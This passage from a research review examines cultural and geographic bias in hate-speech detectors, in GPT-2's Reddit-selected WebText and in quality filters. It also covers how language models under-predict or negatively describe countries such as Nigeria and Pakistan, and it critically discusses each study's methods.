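A word can be on the list because Perspective scores the word itself as toxic or because it often appears next to insults. To distinguish these cases, the team put each noun or name in place of "person" in 33 template sentences, from "You are a person" (toxicity score 0.107) to "I hate person" (0.762), and recorded the new scores. A clustering program then sorted the words into four groups by how they changed the scores.

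| Effect on the template scores | Indian examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raises them, most of all in the middle of the range | muslim, hindu, feminist | Harmless word that the model treats as toxic |
| Raises nearly all of them to a high level | morons, bastards | Insult that the model recognises |
| Raises low scores but hardly changes high ones | presstitute (an insult for journalists) | Local insult that the model partly recognises |
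| Hardly changes them | wife, country; congi (a slur for Congress Party supporters) | Harmless word, or local insult that the model doesn't recognise |

The researchers would have been applying their own norms if they had checked these explanations themselves, so they recruited 25 raters in each country to judge 250 local words, with five ratings per word. They dropped anyone who misjudged more than three of ten control words with known answers. Raters in India found words like "muslim" and "hindu" no more offensive than words that hardly changed the scores, which supports the view that Perspective was wrong to treat "muslim" and "hindu" as it did. They found the partly recognised insults more offensive than either of those sets of words.

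Nigeria was an exception, because raters there found the supposedly harmless group, which included "feminist", "africans" and "maggot", slightly more offensive than the group of local insults. Local raters are also an imperfect standard. The paper notes that its Indian raters probably over-represent the middle class, upper castes and states with technology hubs.

Ghosh and colleagues then tried to correct the errors in a similar model that they had fine-tuned on comments from a news-comment platform. They deleted the training comments that contained misjudged words, replaced the words with a blank, or balanced the numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments for each word. None of these methods reduced the bias much, and the first two made most measures of it worse. The most likely reason is that the model had learned the associations in pretraining, which used books and Wikipedia. Perspective's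 training data isn't public. These results show that a detector can misjudge tweets from other countries, but they don't show that training on tweets causes the errors.

### Detection on an ordinary day

Most tests of detectors use posts that researchers collected by keyword, much like the training data. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 240,000 random tweets, excluding retweets, from one complete day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and 20,000 for each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7 per cent of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2 per cent in Kenya to 1.7 per cent in India.

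The team measured detectors by average precision. The detector ranks all the tweets by score, and for each hateful tweet we calculate the share of hateful tweets among those ranked at or above it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If there are three hateful tweets, at ranks 1, 4 and 10, it is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3, or 60 per cent. A random ranking would score about the same as the overall share of hateful tweets, which is around 0.2 per cent for Kenya.

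The table lists the best detector for each set of tweets, with its average precision (in per cent) on older academic datasets and on HateDay. "Open model" means the best hate-speech classifier the team could download.

| Tweets | Best detector on HateDay | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| German | Open model | 64.3 | 19.3 |
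| Portuguese | Perspective | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5 | 11.1 |
| Arabic | Perspective | 18.7 | 10.2 |
| English | Perspective | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| Turkish | Perspective | 31.4 | 6.5 |
| India | Perspective | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | Open model | 65.7 | 30.9 |
| United States | Perspective | 58.9 | 12.3 |
| Kenya | Perspective | 31.6 | 9.1 |

The five European languages averaged 23.1 per cent and the other three 9.3 per cent, which fits the idea that detectors work better for the societies that supplied their training data. But detection was poor for English and the United States, which have by far the most training data, and much better for India.

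Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the targets of hate matter more to detection than the amount of labelled data. Much of the hate in American tweets was about politics, which academic datasets rarely cover, while the Indian tweets contained a lot of the religious hate that they do cover. Across the 12 sets of tweets, detection was better where the datasets' targets resembled those in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76), and it had no significant relationship with the number of labelled posts. This is plausible, but India's lead may also be partly because hate was more than three times as common in the Indian tweets as in the American ones, which makes a high average precision easier to reach. The estimates are also rough where hate is rare, as in Kenya, where the estimate rests on 31 hateful tweets.

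Everywhere, the detectors mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. On average, 32.3 per cent of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each set were offensive but not hateful.

### Training on Nigerian tweets

The open model that scored well in Nigeria was trained on Nigerian tweets. It scored 30.9 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for Perspective. The comparison is somewhat biased in the open model's favour, because HateDay's annotators followed a definition of hate speech partly taken from the one used to label that model's training data.

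Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) test the remedy more carefully in *NaijaHate*. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users with a Nigerian profile location. About 77 per cent were in English and 7 per cent in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. Four annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled nearly 36,000 of the tweets, including 30,000 chosen at random to test detectors.

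The study varied the labels and the pretraining separately, so we can see what each contributes. It started with XLM-T, a multilingual model that other researchers had further pretrained on 198 million tweets from many countries. After fine-tuning on about 20,000 labelled posts from an American-centred dataset, XLM-T had an average precision of 0.6 per cent on the random Nigerian tweets. After fine-tuning on about 4,000 tweets with Nigerian labels, it reached 22.5 per cent. The American labels had led it to flag a Hausa greeting, the equivalent of "How are you?", because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur. Some of the improvement probably arose because the same four annotators labelled the training and test tweets, so the model could learn their habits as well as Nigerian usage.

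To test the effect of pretraining, the team made NaijaXLM-T, a Nigerian counterpart of XLM-T. It has the same design and the same amount of further pretraining, but all 198 million tweets are Nigerian. With the same Nigerian labels, it reached 33.1 per cent. Nothing else of importance differed, so this is good evidence that the origin of the tweets matters. Pretraining on all 2.2 billion tweets raised the score only to 33.7 per cent.

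BERTweet did just as well without pretraining specifically on Nigerian tweets, scoring 34.0 per cent after training on the Nigerian labels. Other researchers had trained it from scratch on English tweets from no particular country. Most Nigerian tweets are in English, and some were probably in BERTweet's pretraining data. The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so small differences between these models mean little.

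Training data from Nigeria also has to cover a wide enough range of hate speech. XLM-T reached 3.3 per cent after training on an older Nigerian dataset that dealt only with hatred of Fulani herdsmen. Keyword searches also limit coverage. The team had chosen some of its training tweets with a list of Nigerian slurs and group names, but about 94 per cent of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of these words. For other training tweets, the annotators labelled those that an early version of the detector scored highly, then repeated this 25 times with an updated detector. These tweets were more varied than the ones chosen by keyword, and the same number of them produced better detectors.

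Even the best model was far from good enough to remove tweets automatically. If human moderators reviewed the 1 per cent of Nigerian tweets it scored highest, about 9,200 a day, they would see 60 per cent of the hateful ones.

### Large language models as detectors

A large language model can label posts from written instructions, without training on hate-speech labels, but it still picks up norms from pretraining and post-training. Lee and colleagues found that the models they tested in 2023 tended to match labels from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States better than those from Singapore and South Africa. On HateDay, two small models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, did worse than Perspective in all eight languages and all four countries.

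Fine-tuning improves hate-speech detection, but the results depend on the training data. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned small language models on datasets in 14 languages, mostly from Twitter. In every language, these models beat GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024 that was given only instructions. The researchers then trained one model on all the languages together. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that are flagged. The score rose from 90 to 95 for Spanish and from 90 to 94 for German, but fell from 80 to 64 for Persian, from 79 to 66 for Bengali and from 78 to 62 for Malay.

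The amount of training data does not fully explain the drop in scores. The Persian training set was small, but Bengali had as many training posts as English and its score still fell. Taking the same number of posts from every language recovered only a little of the loss. Training on related languages together worked much better, and Bengali reached 83 when grouped with Hindi and Urdu. Similarity between languages was the best predictor of which datasets helped each other, and Bokaei and colleagues treat shared culture only as a possible further reason. Most of their test sets were about half hateful, so detectors with these scores would do far worse on an ordinary day's tweets, where hate speech is much rarer.

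A simpler approach is to change the model's instructions. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) told Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini to answer as a member of a particular group, and the models generally classified posts more accurately when that group was the target of the hate. This instruction resembles the hints that made human annotators more lenient toward African American English, although the model may be imitating a stereotype of the group.

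Newer systems still struggle to judge how somebody uses a word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on hateful and harmless sentences that can share the same slur or swear word. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells online-safety software. The systems ranged from a simple word list to two current "guard models", which are language models trained to screen messages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

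## GPT-2 and the web pages chosen by Reddit users

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages, whereas the hate-speech detectors were trained on posts. Journalists, bloggers and programmers wrote the pages, and Reddit users chose them by posting and upvoting links.

### From a link to a training document

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted more varied text than news or novels, but found that Common Crawl contained many unintelligible pages. Paying people to sort through the web would have cost too much, so they collected every outbound link on Reddit with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). They took this score as a sign that other users had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny".

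A page could enter GPT-2's training data only if a Reddit user had posted a link to it. This favoured pages that people in the United States, Britain and Canada read, since those countries have the most Reddit users. A good article about school fees in Lagos would be left out if nobody on Reddit had linked to it.

Next, the link needed two more upvotes, since a submission starts with one point. These are harder to get in a small community than in a large one. Suppose that one reader in 100 upvotes a link and nobody downvotes it. The link has a 96 per cent chance of getting at least two upvotes if it has 500 readers, but only a 9 per cent chance if it has 50. Pages of interest to a small community are therefore left out more often, even if its members like them just as much.

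OpenAI removed duplicates, so a page with 3 points and a page with 30,000 points each went into WebText once. This kept the most viral pages from dominating the dataset, although large communities still supplied more links.

Finally, OpenAI cleaned the collection. Its software extracted the text of each page, which favoured articles over pages of pictures or video. OpenAI removed Wikipedia because many datasets used to test models draw on it. *WebText Background*, from the OpenWebText2 project, an open imitation of the collection, reports that OpenAI also removed pages in languages other than English. Some French remained inside English pages, such as a news story that quoted and translated a Canadian election candidate's deleted post.

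OpenAI started with 45 million links. The version of the dataset it used for GPT-2 has no links from after December 2017 and contains about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

### Where the pages came from

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists WebText's 20 leading sources, although it labels them the top 15. Google is first, followed by Archive.org, the blog host Blogspot and the code-sharing site GitHub. Seven of the others are news organisations: the New York Times (5th), the Washington Post (7th), the BBC (9th), the Guardian (10th), CNN (13th), HuffPost (15th) and Reuters (17th). The remaining nine are WordPress, Wikia, eBay, Pastebin, Yahoo, Go, IMDb, goo and NIH.

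The newspapers and broadcasters on this list are all American or British. Blogspot, WordPress and GitHub host writers from all over the world, so their high positions show little about where the text came from. Still, OpenAI's description of WebText as "a diverse sampling of the content written in English on the Internet" seems to overstate its diversity. India and Nigeria have large English-language presses, but neither has a newspaper among the 20.

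Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, counted the documents from each site in OpenWebText, the open imitation of WebText. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, with 1.5 per cent each. CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, had the only site in the top ten from outside the United States and Britain. The paper describes mainstream news as the overwhelming majority of the dataset, but the top ten sites supply only about 11 per cent of the documents. The top 1 per cent of sites, about 3,100, supply 75 per cent.

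### Filters that look for similar pages

For GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and used a quality filter to deal with the unintelligible pages. The filter is a classifier that learned to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from three kinds of "high-quality" text: pages linked from Reddit, Wikipedia articles and books. It gives each page a score between 0 and 1:

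score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a constant plus a learned weight for each word and pair of words on the page. Suppose the constant is −1. A page whose weights sum to zero scores 0.27. If phrases typical of news reports add 1.5, z is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. OpenAI then picked pages at random, giving those with higher scores a higher chance.

The filter measures how closely a page's wording resembles the three kinds of example, without considering who wrote the page or whether anybody liked it. A page that no Reddit user had ever seen could therefore get into GPT-3's training data by resembling pages that Reddit users had voted for. An expanded WebText was also part of that data, so Reddit's users influenced GPT-3 in two ways.

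Other developers copied the idea but trained their filters on different pages. The filter for the Pile, an open training corpus, was trained only on pages linked from Reddit. Meta trained the filter for LLaMA, its 2023 model, on pages that Wikipedia cites.

### American school newspapers

Most web pages reveal little about their writers' backgrounds, so it is hard to tell whose writing a filter discards. Gururangan and colleagues therefore used American high-school newspapers. The students who write for them are about the same age, and public statistics describe the area around each school.

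The team rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. They used 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3, a collection of copyrighted e-books, as examples of high-quality text, and 240 million words from Common Crawl for contrast. The rebuilt filter correctly sorted 91.7 per cent of new documents into the two classes.

They then scored 910,000 articles from 2010 to 2019, from 1,410 schools across every state. An interview with a graduating student, who advised younger students to drink coffee and hand in their work, scored 0.001. A report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

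Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

To study the effect of place, the team averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant.

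| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have a degree instead of none | +5.9 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |
| Local homes worth twice as much | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Each difference is modest, but they add up. For example, one school might be in an urban county where 60 per cent of adults have a degree and a typical home costs $800,000, and another of the same size in a rural county where 20 per cent have a degree and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts that the first school will score about 12 points higher, which is a large gap given that it predicts a score of roughly 30 out of 100 for an ordinary public school.

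The data can't fully show which local characteristic is responsible, because rural, poorer, less educated and Republican-voting areas overlap so much in the United States. When the team added the Republican share of the 2016 vote to the regression, rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. When they added the racial mix of the students instead, only home values lost significance. Education and school size remained significant in every version.

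Together, the characteristics explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. The school regression also leaves out what the students wrote about. If students in wealthy suburbs write longer articles and write more about national politics, that could account for some of the gap. The filter would still discard more writing from poorer areas, but a developer could reduce the problem by choosing examples on a wider range of subjects.

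Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other judgements of quality to test whether schools with more resources scored higher because their writing was better. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. The team also ran the filter on 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, and essays about whether to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05.

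### Websites around the world

The school newspapers show that a filter can favour some parts of one country over others. Every school is American, so the newspapers can't show how the filter treats an Indian or Kenyan writer. They also can't isolate Reddit's influence, since Reddit-linked pages made up only a third of the filter's good examples.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on both points in *AboutMe*. They collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl, extracted the owners' jobs and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. The table shows what was left when the team kept only the highest-scoring 10 per cent of pages under each of four filters. If a filter treated all groups equally, it would keep 10 per cent of each.

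| Examples of "high quality" | Used for | Subject kept most often | Jobs kept most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-linked pages | The Pile | News and media (32%) | Game developer (43%), game designer (39%) |
| Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia, books | GPT-3 | News and media (27%) | Correspondent (38%), game developer (37%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA | News and media (28%) | Correspondent (32%), mayor (30%) |
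| Wikipedia | Part of GPT-3's mix | Research and universities (26%) | Laureate (35%), soprano (33%) |

Game developers rank near the top only for the two filters whose examples included Reddit-linked pages. The filter whose examples were all Reddit-linked pages also kept 35 per cent of data scientists' pages and 34 per cent of software engineers'. When the team removed the 10 per cent of pages that scored lowest on this filter, they removed 31 per cent of home inspectors' pages.

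Scores generally varied less by country than by topic, especially for the quality filters. Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia, partly because of their topics. Twenty-nine per cent of the websites from Eastern Asia belonged to a group dominated by product quality and equipment, which most filters scored low. The filters did not significantly favour richer countries, so the link with wealth within the United States doesn't seem to hold worldwide.

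The clearest geographical bias came from programs that identify English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. These programs mistook local names for foreign words and gave lower scores to pages that included a translation. Asian pages scored lowest on all four programs, even after the team accounted for subject and length. The true bias may be larger, because the study began with pages that one of these programs had already classified as English.

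### Young men's links and other people's pages

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, use GPT-2 to argue that a huge dataset can still represent a narrow group. They cite a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. They also argue that harassment drives some people off the large platforms and onto sites that attract fewer links, such as blogs where older people discuss age discrimination. Filters like the one for GPT-3 then select more text of the kind that Reddit's users chose. They conclude that the training data over-represents dominant views, including white supremacist and misogynistic ones.

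The survey fits WebText well because WebText's links end in 2017. It would describe Reddit poorly today, since Pew's 2026 survey implies that only about 54 per cent of Reddit's American users are men. Neither survey shows who submitted links or voted, and those people may be a more lopsided group than users in general.

A bigger weakness in the argument is that GPT-2 was trained on the pages Reddit users linked to, not on their posts. Most reporters at the New York Times and the BBC are not in their twenties, and journalists have a demographic skew of their own. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2018 count in which racial minorities made up 37 per cent of the American population but 17 per cent of newsroom staff. That skew comes from the news industry, so a more balanced group of Reddit users would also have passed it on if they had linked to the same news outlets.

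Reddit's users had a more direct influence on which subjects GPT-2's training data covered. The high scores for game developers and software engineers are consistent with a young, male user base, though they don't prove that young men's votes were the cause. The blogs by older people also illustrate this influence, because they could enter WebText only if someone on Reddit found and shared them and others upvoted them.

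There is less evidence about extreme views. Bender and colleagues report that other researchers found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites (about 3.4 per cent of the total) and 63,000 from banned Reddit communities (about 0.8 per cent) among the 8 million documents in GPT-2's training data. To show that extreme views are over-represented, one would have to compare these shares with how common such views are among the public.

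A direct test would be to train two models of the same design, one on Reddit-linked pages and the other on an equal number of pages chosen in some other way, and compare their answers. Neither Bender and colleagues nor Lucy and colleagues did this. Tests of GPT-2's writing, such as its stories about people of different nationalities, measure the combined effect of the users who chose the pages, the people who wrote them and the data cleaning.

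### Licences and lawsuits

Some developers also train on Reddit posts themselves. Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, contains Reddit posts and comments alongside a much larger amount of web text. Reddit now sells access to its data. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt notes that it has a deal with Google. Reddit also announced a deal with OpenAI in 2024.

Reddit has also gone to court over unlicensed use, including in a case against Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, a judge found in September 2026 that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, citing an alleged 100,000 visits by the company's bots. The ruling leaves the five claims to a state court.

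In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and several companies that collect web data, including SerpApi. Reddit alleges that they took its users' posts from Google's search results, as MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) explains. A federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Masnick opposes the suit in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), pointing out that the copyright in the posts belongs to the users who wrote them and that SerpApi was copying from Google. A judge dismissed a similar case by Google against SerpApi in July 2026 but allowed Google to file again.

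These cases are about permission and payment, but they could also affect which groups are over-represented in training data. Developers who can't afford a licence may turn to old copies of Reddit, made when a larger share of its users were men.

### Filters that use a language model's judgement

Newer filters often use a language model to rate each page. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. A smaller model, trained to predict these judgements, then rated every document in a corpus of 260 billion tokens on each quality.

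The team then drew documents at random, giving higher-rated ones better odds. At their preferred setting, a document rated one standard deviation above another was about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. Models trained on text chosen for educational value did about as well as a model trained on 50 per cent more text chosen at random. Selecting documents that resembled Wikipedia or books gave worse results than random choice, which is a reason to doubt filters based on resemblance. However, the trial used small models, a different method from GPT-3's filter and a corpus that others had already cleaned.

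Wettig and colleagues also tested their filter on the websites that Lucy and colleagues had collected, keeping 10 per cent of the pages. When they selected for required expertise, they kept 22 per cent of the pages by postdoctoral researchers and 6 per cent of those by women who called themselves "mommy". Regional differences were smaller, with selection for writing style keeping 12 per cent of the pages from Southern and Western Europe and 8 per cent of those from Eastern Asia. All these gaps were much wider when they kept only the highest-rated pages instead of drawing at random.

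The ratings also favoured English over other languages on Wikipedia, even though GPT-3.5 had been instructed to ignore language. Reddit's influence may persist here too, because GPT-3.5 succeeded GPT-3, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5's training data. Wettig and colleagues measured which pages their filter kept and how well the resulting models did on standard tests. They did not test whether the models treated any region or group differently, and they say the effect of such filtering on finished models is not yet well documented.

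## Which countries language models name and how they describe them

Filters affect which pages a model learns from, but users see only the model's output. Researchers can test that output directly by giving the model the start of a sentence about where somebody lives and recording the probability it assigns to each country.

### Completing "I live in"

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, found that GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Per English speaker, Canada got roughly 35 times as much probability. They use the term geographical erasure for cases where a model gives a country a much lower probability than its share of the reference population. As the reference population, they used the English speakers of 127 countries,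 as listed on Wikipedia, because the models they tested were trained mainly on English text.

For each country, they calculated the probability that its name follows the prompt. A name may consist of several tokens ("Uganda" splits into "U", "g" and "anda"), in which case they multiplied the tokens' probabilities. They added up alternative names such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", then rescaled the results so that the 127 countries summed to one. A country belongs to the erasure set if

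s / p > r

where s is its share of the English speakers, p is the model's probability and r is a threshold, which they set at 3. A second formula measures how severe the erasure is:

ER = Σ s · ln(s / p)

The sum includes only the countries in the erasure set. The logarithm depends on the relative shortfall, so small countries also count, and multiplying by s gives more weight to shortfalls that affect more people.

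Here is an example with four invented countries:

| Country | Share of English speakers (s) | Model's probability (p) | s / p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvia | 40% | 68% | 0.6 |
| Borea | 30% | 23% | 1.3 |
| Cassia | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Dorma | 10% | 4% | 2.5 |

Only Cassia is above the threshold, so ER = 0.20 × ln 4, or about 0.28. Dorma gets less than half of its share but adds nothing to the score. With a threshold of 2, Dorma would count too, and ER would rise to 0.37. Schwöbel and colleagues chose 3 because it is the whole number at which ER comes closest to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This standard measure of the difference between two distributions sums the same term over all countries. The choice is a mathematical convenience, and they point out that an American guideline on hiring discrimination would imply a threshold of 1.25.

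The score is based on the model's probabilities, so users could see much more erasure than the score measures if the program always picks the most likely country.

### The countries that models underpredict

A single prompt might give an odd result, so the team had ChatGPT rephrase the sentence and kept 16 versions, such as "My home country is". Changing the subject to "she", "my uncle" and so on produced 955 prompts, all of which led to some erasure.

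The team tested ten models: four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, the larger GPT-NeoX, and two sizes of OpenLLaMA, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA. Of the 127 countries, 105 were not erased by any model, but all ten models erased Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini. Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda are among the 12 countries with the most English speakers. Larger models did about as badly as smaller ones.

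The most likely cause is how often the training text mentions each country. Schwöbel and colleagues counted country names in the Pile, the training corpus of GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX had an ER of 0.46 when measured against countries' shares of English speakers, but only 0.08 when measured against their shares of mentions in the Pile. The mentions themselves also had an ER of 0.46 when measured against English speakers. The model therefore closely reproduced the frequencies in its training text, where the shortfall was already present. This is a correlation, since nobody trained a second model on a corpus with more balanced mentions. The counts also reflect which countries people wrote about, not where they lived.

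The tests measure geocentric output but not its source, so they don't show that social media caused the erasure. Developers trained most of the models in this section on the general web, books and reference works, and social-media posts made up a small or unknown part of the training data. GPT-2 has the closest link to a social-media platform, because Reddit users chose the web pages it was trained on. But OpenLLaMA, whose training text came mostly from Common Crawl, erased the same five countries.

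The team also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to reduce ER directly. After five passes through the training prompts, average ER on prompts it had not seen fell from 0.61 to 0.007, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose slightly, from 24.7 to 25.9. Fine-tuning the model to match the exact shares of all 127 countries raised perplexity more, to 29.5. Changing the temperature barely helped.

The correction carried over well to new pronouns but less well to new verbs, such as "reside in" instead of "live in". This suggests the model had partly learned how to finish certain sentences. The experiment doesn't show that the model would mention Nigeria more often in a story, or that it contains any more information about the country.

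### Which population to compare with

The results depend on the choice of English speakers as the reference population. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, question this choice. In their definition, a researcher who claims to have found erasure must specify six things:

- who or what the output erases
- where to look for the erasure, for example in a model's answers
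- which unjust or otherwise undesirable pattern the output repeats
- what knowledge the output ought to reflect
- what a better output would look like
- how the actual output plays the target down by comparison

For some outputs, a better version is easy to specify. One example in the paper is a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". A better summary would state that police officers shot and killed him. The original wording repeats the press's known habit of obscuring the role of the police.

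The right probabilities are harder to specify for "I live in". Liu and colleagues ask why they should match the home countries of the world's English speakers rather than, say, those of the model's users. They also find it unclear whether the test measures the erasure of Pakistan or of Pakistanis who speak English.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the model's users live in the invented country of Alvia, 25 per cent in Borea, 10 per cent in Cassia and 5 per cent in Dorma. Cassia's ratio becomes 2, and the same model erases none of the four countries.

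Still, current users seem a poor standard. A model that works badly for Nigerians will probably attract few Nigerian users, which would then make its poor coverage of Nigeria look justified. English speakers are a more sensible reference for an English-language model, because they could use it. Counts of English speakers are rough, though. Many are self-reported, they mix fluent speakers with beginners, and they are missing for much of central Africa. Errors in the counts could put a country just over the threshold, but the gap between Canada and Pakistan in GPT-2 is too large for such errors to explain.

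### GPT-2's stories about nationalities

A model can also name a country often but describe it negatively. In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 continue prompts such as "The French people are". They generated 100 stories for each of 193 nationalities and, for comparison, 100 from "The people are". They then scored each story's sentiment from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive) with VADER, a program that uses a list of words rated by people.

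The table shows three of the five highest-scoring countries and three of the five lowest. The news column gives the average for 50 English-language articles from or about each country. The last column gives the scores after the researchers added "hopeful" or "hardworking" before the nationality.

| Country | GPT-2's stories | News articles | Stories with a positive adjective in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
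| France | 0.375 | 0.501 | 0.672 |
| Finland | 0.358 | 0.605 | 0.524 |
| United Kingdom | 0.287 | 0.102 | 0.572 |
| Sierra Leone | −0.702 | 0.232 | 0.079 |
| Tunisia | −0.722 | 0.063 | 0.199 |
| South Sudan | −0.728 | 0.169 | 0.170 |

The most frequent adjectives in the stories about France included "good" and "best". For Tunisia they included "violent" and "terrorist".

Venkit and colleagues link the sentiment scores to the number of internet users in each country. Scores averaged 0.495 for the countries with the most internet users and 0.176 for those with the fewest, compared with about 0.30 for the stories without a nationality. They report that sentiment had a correlation of 0.818 with the number of internet users and 0.935 with national income.

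These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they seem to describe only a few group averages. Both can be reproduced almost exactly from the published averages of five groups of countries for internet users (including one for countries without data) and four for income. The correlation across 193 individual countries could be much lower. The average of 0.495 is also puzzling because it is higher than the score of France, which is reported as the most positive country.

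A country's number of internet users is a poor guide to how much of GPT-2's training data its people wrote. China and India have the most users, but OpenAI collected English pages, and few people in China write in English.

The comparison with news is more convincing. The five lowest-scoring countries averaged 0.83 lower in GPT-2's stories than in the articles, while the five highest averaged only 0.11 lower. Some of this difference arises because the researchers picked the countries with the most extreme GPT-2 scores, but with 100 stories per country, chance can't explain a drop from 0.17 to −0.73.

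GPT-2's training text is a likelier explanation. It included a lot of American and British news, and Libya and South Sudan, two of the five lowest-scoring countries, had civil wars in the years before OpenAI collected it. GPT-2 may therefore continue "The South Sudanese people are" like a war report. The comparison articles included local news, which also covers football matches and school openings. If this is right, GPT-2's stories are negative because it learned from outsiders who write about a country mainly when something has gone wrong there.

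With the positive adjectives in the prompt, the differences between groups of countries were no longer statistically significant. But the model is unchanged, so a user who types "The Tunisian people are" will still get the same kind of stories as before.

### The countries that come up in eight languages

In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023) tested whether a model names different countries depending on the language it writes in. They used GPT-2 in English and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian.

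Researchers identified the units inside each model that responded most strongly to news about a particular country, such as Argentina. They then artificially activated these units while the model continued a prompt about another country, such as "In Colombia". They did this for every pairing of 67 countries, using five prompts per pairing and generating five sentences per prompt, which produced about 112,000 sentences per language. Software linked the people, places and organisations in the sentences to countries.

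Both GPT-2 and BLOOM named the United States most often. In GPT-2's English output, the United Kingdom, China, India and France came next. In BLOOM's output across all eight languages, the next four were France, India, the United Kingdom and China. In every language, the ten most common countries took up a larger share of the generated text than of the news articles the researchers had collected. The country mentioned in the prompt generally had less influence than this overall preference, although its influence varied by language.

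About 11.5 per cent of the people, places and organisations the models named were American. Each of the 67 countries appeared in the same number of prompts, so an even spread would have given each about 1.5 per cent. An even spread is too strict a standard, since a realistic text about Colombia may well mention the United States. News coverage is a better standard, but it is also slanted toward powerful countries, and the news articles used for comparison were deliberately more recent than the models' training data. The software also relies on Wikidata, which covers Western countries better than others.

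The models favoured powerful countries even though they had learned roughly where countries are. Neighbouring countries tended to activate the same units, and in BLOOM the Latin American, African and European countries formed fairly clear clusters.

Language and place were also linked inside BLOOM, which wrote nearly 6 per cent of its sentences in a different language from the prompt. When the prompt began "In Colombia" in English and the researchers activated the units for Argentina, BLOOM often continued in Spanish. Faisal and Anastasopoulos worry that a Peruvian who uses a model to produce Spanish text about local life might get text about more powerful countries instead. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because Spanish wasn't one of the eight languages.

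### Ratings of places and knowledge of them

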